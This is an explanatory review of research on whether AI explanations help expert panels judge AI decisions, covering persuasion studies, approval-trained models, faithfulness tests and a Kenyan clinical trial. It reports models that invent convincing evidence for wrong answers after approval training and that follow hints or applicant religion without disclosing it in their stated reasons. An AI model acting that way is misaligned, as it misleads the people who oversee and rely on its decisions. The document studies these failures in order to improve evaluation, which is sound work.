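Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment close to this test. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian entrance exam. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right.

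Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it produces before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
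| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

(Some studies publish only precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. When half the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Applied to this paper's own precision and recall, the formula gives 53% with no explanation, 58% with an argument for the answer and 47% with arguments both ways, nearly the same as in the table.)

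Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones, and the reasoning trace widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. Participants who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points and of right answers by 14.

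The group given two-sided arguments still accepted wrong answers least often, which would matter if a false approval did much more harm than a false rejection. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a ten-point difference between two groups.

Palod and colleagues chose participants who, unlike an expert panel, were unlikely to be able to check the answers. Even the most successful groups judged only 60% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. On problems where participants said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was highest with no explanation (80%) and lowest with arguments for and against (62%). Those groups were probably very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that explanations that help novices will also help experts.

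Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. A panel's high marks for an agent's reasons are therefore poor evidence that the reasons improved the panel's judgment. (Whether the reasons describe how the agent really decided is a separate question.)

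*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result with questions about everyday life. People read arguments by GPT-4o for an answer, against it, or both, then rated how plausible the answer was on a five-step scale from "impossible" to "very likely". Each answer got five ratings in each condition. The table averages the mean ratings from the study's two sets of 50 questions.

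| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| For and against | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

All three kinds of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take it to be only plausible. Arguments against lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. Showing both sides also lowered the ratings of right answers but hardly changed those of wrong ones.

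The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the difference may be due to different raters. But the other three conditions were part of a single experiment, where the average rating of a wrong answer differed by almost a point depending on whether people read the case for or against it.

The two studies may disagree because their participants knew different amounts. Most people can answer a question about everyday life without help, so an argument can teach them little and may easily confuse them. People who don't know how to solve a physics problem may learn something even from a biased argument. If this explanation is right, experts on a panel will probably respond to arguments like the first group on routine cases and like the second on cases outside their specialty.

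In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the relevant facts and an AI's prediction. Some also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive way.

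None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase from explanations seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on how often people followed the AI, perhaps because they sounded exaggerated. Organisers therefore can't rule out a problem by checking that an agent's reasons avoid pushy language.

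Explanations can help when readers are able to check them. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, 60% of which were right. Explanations by a language model raised participants' agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its wrong answers that they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

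A logic question contains everything needed to test each step of an argument, so readers can find a false step. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, where it is harder to compare words with the picture, explanations brought no significant benefit. This suggests that an agent's reasons will be more useful to a panel if they cite specific places in the case file and the experts have time to check them.

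### What happens when developers train on approval

An agent's reasons may become more persuasive without anyone intending it, because developers often train models on human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people tend to approve. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested how this training affects the people who grade the answers. They trained small models to answer reading questions and write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. Evaluators then graded answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

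Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On reading questions with a reward based on general preferences, the evaluators' error rate rose from 41% to 48%, and their false approval rate rose from 47% to 70%. With a reward based on ratings of similar arguments, the error rate rose from 43% to 59% and false approval from 41% to 65%. On programs, the error rate rose from 31% to 46% and false approval from 30% to 48%.

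After training, the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending another, which gave the evaluators an easy clue. Evaluators judging programs could write and run their own tests, but the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of them. These evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the faults they missed.

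These models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the effect may be a different size with a current agent and a panel that has more time. But the experiment gives developers a reason to repeat the test after each round of training. If a developer uses a panel's approvals to train the next version of the agent, that version's false approval rate may be higher than the one measured before.

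### Whether experts resist persuasion

People who doubt expert ratings often cite the Dr. Fox lecture. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor pose as an expert and give audiences that included psychiatrists and psychologists a lively lecture with almost no meaningful content. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something from meaningless material. The audiences rated the lecture favourably.

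The Doctor Fox study is weak evidence about expert panels. The lecture was about mathematical game theory and medical education, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of 40 years of research on the effect. The listeners were professionals but not game theorists, and a physicist might have been just as unable to judge the lecture. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and rejected the idea that the speaker had seduced listeners into believing they had learned something. People can enjoy a lecture and rate it highly without believing that it taught them much.

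A lively style may also deserve part of the higher rating it gets. In *The Dr. Fox effect*, Ware and Williams showed each of 207 students one of six lectures, which differed in how much they covered and how engagingly the speaker delivered them. Students rated the engaging lectures more highly and also did better on a test after watching them. Style may help experts assess an agent's reasons in a similar way, since they are more likely to notice a relevant fact in a clear explanation than in a muddled one.

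A field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, is closer to what a panel does. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real applications to a health competition. Seventy-two counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. Participants screened applications without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and reasons. Everyone could read the full application, with a timer set to two and a half minutes.

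Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons for its judgments on subjective criteria, such as whether an application was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The effect was about the same for experts and non-experts. Reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. This is a problem for panels because they mostly grade matters of judgment.

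Still, the recommendation mattered more than the reasons. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application, 38% of the decisions by people working alone agreed with it. Agreement was about 60% when people saw the recommendation and 65% when they also saw reasons. Withholding the reasons from a panel therefore removes only some of the agent's influence. To remove the rest, the experts would have to decide the case themselves before seeing what the agent did.

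Lane and colleagues' later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that the AI's recommendations improved screening quality but that adding reasons did not improve it further. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a newer version of the experiment, in which the reasons made people more likely to reject applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. So reasons can produce false rejections as well as false approvals, depending on what the agent recommends.

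Trials with physicians also suggest that expertise offers limited protection against flawed AI output. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

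The most detailed recent evidence comes from a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

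Chanda and colleagues then looked at cases where either the physician or the system was right and the other was wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted the system's right answer | Gave up their own right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 points |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 26 points |
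| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 29 points |

Physicians became much more willing to accept the system's answer when a source seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, and 15 abandoned right answers out of 23 is worrying. But apparent support was also a useful clue, because physicians saw it in 71% of the cases where the system was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. That difference is why the gap for all cases is larger than the gap in either row above it.

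The study can't show whether the sources helped on balance. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The physicians also saw the answer and the sources together, so nobody knows how many would have judged the answer differently on its own. Showing the sources to a random half of the physicians would have separated the two effects.

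### Grading the decision apart from its presentation

Experts can record that an answer is well written but wrong if the rating form scores those qualities separately. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two senior medical interns graded two models' answers to 40 rare diagnostic cases. Each case came in five versions, from the full story to one without most of the important clues. The panel graded seven qualities separately, each from 0 to 1.

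On the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini's answers scored 0.88 for communication but only 0.45 for the precision of the diagnosis. So raters can avoid a halo effect, at least when the form defines each quality clearly and they practise using it together beforehand.

However, clinicians had identified the correct diagnosis for every case in advance, and the panel seems to have had those answers while grading, an advantage most panels lack. A fluent explanation is much easier to resist when you already know its conclusion is wrong. The result shows that experts can keep the two grades separate, but not that they would have spotted the wrong diagnoses unaided.

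Some of the grades for reasoning also depended more on style than the grades for diagnosis did. GPT-4o-mini's score for how well it justified its diagnosis never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The other model, a smaller medical one called HuatuoGPT-o1, often scored 0.25 when its diagnosis was wrong. A low score was therefore a useful sign of a wrong diagnosis with HuatuoGPT-o1, but much less so with GPT-4o-mini. As agents become more fluent, experts will probably learn less from how good their reasons look.

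AI judges did worse than the human panel in the same study. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four of them 142 outputs that the panel had marked as failures, along with the correct diagnoses. The strictest judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 48% of the outputs. It passed 15.5% when grading the precision of the diagnosis, but 97% when grading how well the answer had weighed alternative diagnoses. Narrow questions with a definite answer seem to protect AI judges from being swayed by fluent writing, and they probably protect people too. An organiser without an answer key can get some of the same protection by having experts write down their own decision, then grade the agent's decision, and only then read its reasons.

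## What a good rating of the reasons shows about how the agent decided

An agent might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode, then write a sound paragraph about how small her income is compared with the repayments. An expert who reads only the paragraph may rightly rate its logic highly, but can't see that the postcode caused the refusal. An expert who reads the whole file can see the postcode, but still doesn't know what the agent would have decided if the applicant had lived elsewhere.

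The agent's explanation is plausible, because it convinces a reader, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't describe what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. The explanation doesn't have to cover every calculation inside the model. In the loan case, it would be enough for the agent to say that it had counted the applicant's postcode against her.

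Experts might well give that admission a lower grade than the paragraph about income, since few would accept a postcode as grounds for refusal. A developer who picks the agent with the highest-rated reasons may therefore pick one that omits its worst reasons. Experts can also disagree with faithful reasons because a model reaches decisions differently from them. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used software to pick out the passages that drove a model's predictions about human rights cases. The passages did well on tests of faithfulness but differed substantially from those legal experts would have relied on.

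Something close to the postcode case has happened with a real model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on loans, job applications and university admissions. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and argued in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. An expert who saw only one of the explanations could easily have approved of it.

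### Changing the facts and watching the decision

To test whether reasons are faithful, researchers change something and see whether the decision changes with it.

A tester can change a fact that the reasons cite. If the agent says it refused a loan because of the applicant's low income, the tester can raise the income until that reason no longer applies. If the agent still refuses, income was not the whole explanation. This test can miss a real cause when there are several. If the applicant's income and debts would each justify a refusal, changing either one alone makes no difference, even if the agent considered both. The test also can't reveal the effect of a fact the reasons omit, such as the applicant's postcode, because the decision may depend on both that fact and a cited one.

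The most direct way to detect that an agent relied on a postcode its reasons omit is to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues used this approach to test other factors, comparing decisions on different versions of 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision changed. An effect of this size can't be seen in a single application. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, their method detected 34 of 40 such biases. The method only finds factors that somebody thinks to test, and an edit may change more than intended, since a new postcode also suggests different house prices.

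Testers can also plant a hint, such as a note in the file saying that a senior manager expects a refusal. If the decision changes to match the note and the stated reasons don't mention it, the tester knows that the reasons left out something important. But an agent that admits to following the note may still hide the effect of a postcode, and if the agent ignores the note, the test reveals nothing about its reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests are becoming less useful because capable models are increasingly unaffected by the hints.

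All these tests need repeating, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

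Investigating one such behaviour, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost them about $1 to $2. At that price, the organisers of the invented panel could examine all 200 decisions for a few hundred dollars, although long case files would cost more. Looking inside the model probably wouldn't save the organisers this money. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI investigator predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

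### "Right Answer, Wrong Reason"

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether models' medical explanations name the facts their answers depended on. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked for an answer, the reasoning and the key clinical concepts behind it. They then removed each cited concept from the question, one at a time, and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time.

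Three common signs of reliability did not identify the answers that depended on the cited concepts:

- **Accuracy.** Removing a cited concept changed the answer 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong.
- **Consistency.** The more consistently a model answered a question over ten runs, the less its answer depended on the concepts it cited (a correlation of −0.47).
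- **Consensus.** Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. That may be true, but their results have other plausible explanations. An easy question usually contains several clues to the answer, so a model can use all of them and still answer correctly when one is missing, as a good doctor often would.

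A model that is unsure may also change its answer after any edit, even one that removes nothing important. The researchers' own test of harmless rewording suggests this happened often.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
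| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did, so some of the 23.3% is probably due to instability. Instability could also explain much of the result on consistency, because an answer that varies from run to run will often change after a removal too. It could also explain much of the result on wrong answers, because models are more likely to give wrong answers when they are unsure.

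The low overlap between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because lists from the same model also overlapped by only about 3% to 14% between runs. The models may have used different names for the same clinical idea.

The researchers also don't always make clear what they removed. In their worked example, GPT-4o-mini attributes a newborn's problems to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. They count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cause of the answer because removing it changed the answer, but the term is the model's own conclusion and doesn't appear in the case as printed.

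The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how many cited reasons mattered, and Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their score could be too high or too low. They are still right to warn about accuracy, consistency and consensus, because these describe the answers without testing what produced them. A better experiment would reverse facts rather than only delete them, remove several at once, and compare the results with those from removing facts the model did not cite.

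### Whether a reader can tell which reasons mattered

Careful reading may not show an expert which reasons mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether AI judges could identify the steps that mattered in solutions to mathematics problems. They restarted a small model's reasoning 50 times from each step to measure how much that step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, two sentences in which the model checked its own work looked equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

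Judges that read only the text were poor at finding the steps that mattered, and training them helped mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges considered most important, 55% to 60% mattered in solutions with a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% did in solutions with a correct one. These judges were models, but an expert who reads an agent's reasons also has only text as evidence.

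Du and colleagues also found fewer influential steps on easier problems, where the model was often likely to reach its answer before it began to reason. This supports the more charitable reading of *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, that correct answers seemed independent of any one reason because the questions were easy.

### How often models disclose what influenced them

Barez and colleagues describe an early hint test from 2023, in which Turpin and others arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, but never mentioned it in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When hints influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

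*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended that test to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

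These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Classifying the same responses by a different method raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because his hints were more explicit or he counted acknowledgments more generously. A developer who quotes a single disclosure rate for an agent should also publish the hints and the rule for counting acknowledgments.

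Most of these acknowledgments were in the models' hidden reasoning traces, which a panel usually doesn't see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses where the model had followed one. About a third of the visible answers contained such words. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the hidden reasoning, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times without a single visible mention.

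That third may be too low for an agent that has to give reasons, because Young's prompts asked the models to select an answer but not to explain it. The figures for hidden reasoning may be too high, because words on his list such as "source" or "evaluation" can easily appear by chance in a long text.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a complicated process has to omit something. They generated 128 explanations for each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one in a set of 16 would mention a professor's suggestion. That chance was nearly 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. When the hint was in the question's metadata, generating more explanations did little to raise the chance of a mention.

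The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is fair for researchers, but it doesn't help a panel much. Experts normally read one explanation, and if it omits the postcode, they will be misled whichever term we use. The 90% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if each explanation independently had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it about 89% of the time.

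### What approved reasons predict about new cases

A panel rates past decisions, but people want to know how the agent will handle new cases. If the agent refuses someone a loan, citing low income, experts who approve that reason will expect it to lend to a similar applicant who earns more, and to refuse one on the same income who lives in a different area. Those expectations are reasonable if income drove the refusal, but they will be wrong for both applicants if the postcode did.

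Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's stated reasons help others predict its decisions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models saw one decision and predicted what the tested model would decide in a similar case, which usually differed in one or two facts. When they also read the tested model's explanation, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors, which raised their accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. This is good evidence that stated reasons usually contain some information about how a model decides.

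Much of that information, however, may come from having a sensible account of the case rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude instead of GPT, for example) that had made the same decision, and the replacement provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A sensible account is useful because models often decide for ordinary reasons, so it will be least useful when a model has decided for an unusual reason.

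In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An expert could have approved of the principle in the first case without learning anything about how the model would choose in the second.

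A panel can test whether an agent's reasons help experts predict its decisions. The organisers can change one or two facts in each of 40 cases, show the agent's original reasons to a random half of the experts, and ask all of them to predict its new decisions. If the reasons don't improve the predictions, a high rating of the reasons is no evidence about how the agent will handle new cases.

### Checking reasons as a court checks a judgment

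One could reply that the real cause of a decision doesn't matter if the reasons for it are good. An appeal court usually checks whether the judge got the facts and the law right, and whether they support the outcome, without trying to discover what went through the judge's mind. The legal expert in the study by Namazov and colleagues similarly judged whether the selected passages supported a finding that a state had violated someone's rights, and whether they were sufficient for that finding. Barez and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook knowledge. The justification would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis.

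Checking the justification is enough when someone reviews each decision before it takes effect, can verify the facts, and finds that they settle the matter. If a lender's rules require refusing anyone below a certain income, and the applicant earns less than that, the refusal follows the rules whatever caused the agent to make it.

A good rating of the reasons isn't enough when the facts could support more than one decision. Claude Sonnet 4 could argue for approving or refusing an application from the same debt-to-income ratio, so each decision might survive review even if the model favoured applicants of some religions over others. A reviewer who reads one file at a time can't see that pattern. Courts have the same problem, which is one reason judges must withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, however well they would have written the judgment. A good rating also isn't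 enough when the agent will act without review, because nobody will be there to reject a bad justification.

Barez and colleagues defend demanding faithful reasons from an agent, even though people also rationalise their decisions. They argue that we can often check a person's account against other evidence, and that training can teach models to hide their objectives. Agents are also easier to test with repeated cases, because organisers can show an agent the same loan file 30 times with only the postcode changed, starting it afresh each time so that it has no memory of the earlier versions. A loan officer who saw all 30 would soon realise what the test was about.

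## Checking ratings against known answers and outcomes

To find out how often a panel's ratings are right, organisers have to compare them with something outside the panel. They can plant cases with known answers among the ones the experts grade, follow real decisions to see how they turn out, or ask experts to judge the decisions again once more is known. Planting cases is usually quickest, and it lets organisers correct the approval rate for the experts' mistakes.

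### Correcting the approval rate

Suppose that a share g of the agent's decisions are good. The experts approve a share t of the good decisions (the true approval rate) and a share f of the bad ones (the false approval rate). The overall approval rate, A, combines the two:

A = g × t + (1 − g) × f

Solving for g gives the share of good decisions:

g = (A − f) ÷ (t − f)

The experts would approve a fraction f of the agent's decisions if all of them were bad, and a fraction t if all were good. The formula measures how far the actual approval rate lies along the range from f to t.

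In the test of stated reasons described earlier, the invented panel's experts approved 95% of good decisions and 50% of bad ones when they saw no reasons. If the 92% approval rate came from experts grading in that way, (92 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50) = 93% of the agent's decisions were good. When the experts saw the reasons, they approved 96% of good decisions and 80% of bad ones, so a 92% approval rate would mean that only (92 − 80) ÷ (96 − 80) = 75% were good. The same approval rate could therefore mean that about 13 out of 200 decisions were bad, or that 50 were.

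When t and f are close, small errors change the result a lot. This table shows the share of good decisions that a 92% approval rate would imply.

| False approval rate | True approval rate 94% | True approval rate 96% | True approval rate 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| 80% | 86% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

When experts' approval rates for good and bad decisions are 45 points apart, an error of one point in the overall approval rate changes the estimated share of good decisions by about two points. When the rates are 16 points apart, the same error changes the estimate by about six points. If the rates are equal, the formula divides by zero and cannot give an estimate, because the approvals provide no information about how many decisions are good.

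When most decisions are good, the estimated share of good decisions depends more on the true approval rate than on the false approval rate. Organisers should therefore measure the true rate carefully too, rather than assume that experts approve nearly all good decisions. For example, if the true rate is 96% and the false rate is 80%, lowering the true rate by two points raises the estimate from 75% to 86%, while lowering the false rate by two points raises it only to 78%.

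With 40 good and 40 bad planted decisions, and about 100 ratings of each kind with reasons and 100 without, the margin of error would be roughly 25 points either way for the 75% and about 10 points for the 93%. If the formula gives a share above 100% or below zero, either chance has distorted the measured rates or those rates don't apply to the agent's real decisions.

### Why rates from planted cases may not carry over

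The correction assumes that experts rate the agent's real decisions the same way they rated the planted ones. They may not, because cases with settled answers are unusual. For example, a patient has a confirmed diagnosis because somebody ordered a confirming test, and doctors order such tests for some kinds of patient more than others.

The agent's real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Agents probably make more mistakes on confusing cases, which may confuse the experts too. If experts approve 50% of planted errors but 75% of real ones, a 92% approval rate means that 85% of the decisions were good, rather than 93%. Real good decisions may also be harder to recognise than planted ones, which would make the estimate too low. If experts approve 93% of them instead of 95%, and still approve 50% of errors, the share of good decisions is 98%.

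Organisers can reduce these problems by planting mistakes the same agent has made before, which they might find through complaints or audits. Somebody has already caught these mistakes, though, so they may be easier to spot than average. Organisers can also spread the planted cases thinly among real ones, since experts who notice that half the decisions are wrong will become suspicious of the rest. If there are enough planted cases, it's better to measure the rates and apply the formula separately for routine and difficult cases. Organisers should publish the range of answers that plausible rates would give, because a single corrected figure looks more certain than it is.

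### Better ratings in Kenyan clinics

Another way to check ratings is to see whether better-rated decisions lead to better results. The fullest attempt comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that worked with OpenAI on a tool, AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year qualification and treat patients on their own. As the officer types notes, AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

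*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, although the totals for its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool or the purpose of the study, then used the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits to grade four parts of each visit from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error.

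| Part of the visit | Reduction in rated errors | Error rate without and with the tool | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% and 19% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10% | 35% and 31% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% and 29% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% and 49% | 0.22 |

(The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.)

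All four reductions were statistically significant. They come from the main part of the study, when managers were coaching the officers to act on the alerts. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

The low kappas are less damaging here than they might seem. By the correction formula, the difference between two groups' approval rates equals the real difference in good decisions multiplied by (t − f). If the physicians made the same kinds of mistake with both groups, those mistakes would have made the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

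More seriously, the physicians saw only the written record. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a fuller note matters most. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect better records rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

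When Korom and colleagues had two AI models grade the visits, the models' grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' grades did. The researchers suggest this may be because a language model had also checked the notes while the officers were writing them. An AI judge may give notes higher grades for including the details that an AI assistant prompts officers to add.

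### What happened to the patients

Penda called patients eight days after their visit. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and about 60% of the outcome data was missing. Patients in the two groups were also about equally likely to make an unplanned return visit or go to another clinic.

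The Penda study was too small to tell whether the tool helped patients feel better. If the true rates of patients not feeling better were 3.8% and 4.3%, a study would need about 24,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Penda had outcomes for fewer than 8,000 per group. The results are compatible with no benefit or with a reduction of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of the cases.

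Rated quality and patient outcomes can also differ in a large study. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients Penda reached felt better. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the treatment, so a better decision often makes no visible difference within eight days. Some errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, may mainly harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria.

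Patients' behaviour can even be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicine was all judged appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A developer who used "did not seek care elsewhere" as a measure of success might train an agent to overprescribe.

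Good advice also has no effect if nobody acts on it. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including reports of one death in each group. AI Consult produced red alerts in both fatal cases. In one, the officer was in the group that could not see the alerts. In the other, the alerts recommended oxygen and a further check of an infant's breathing, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

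### The later trial

A smaller trial, designed mainly to measure patient outcomes, began days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They followed nearly all the patients for 14 days, so missing data was a much smaller problem.

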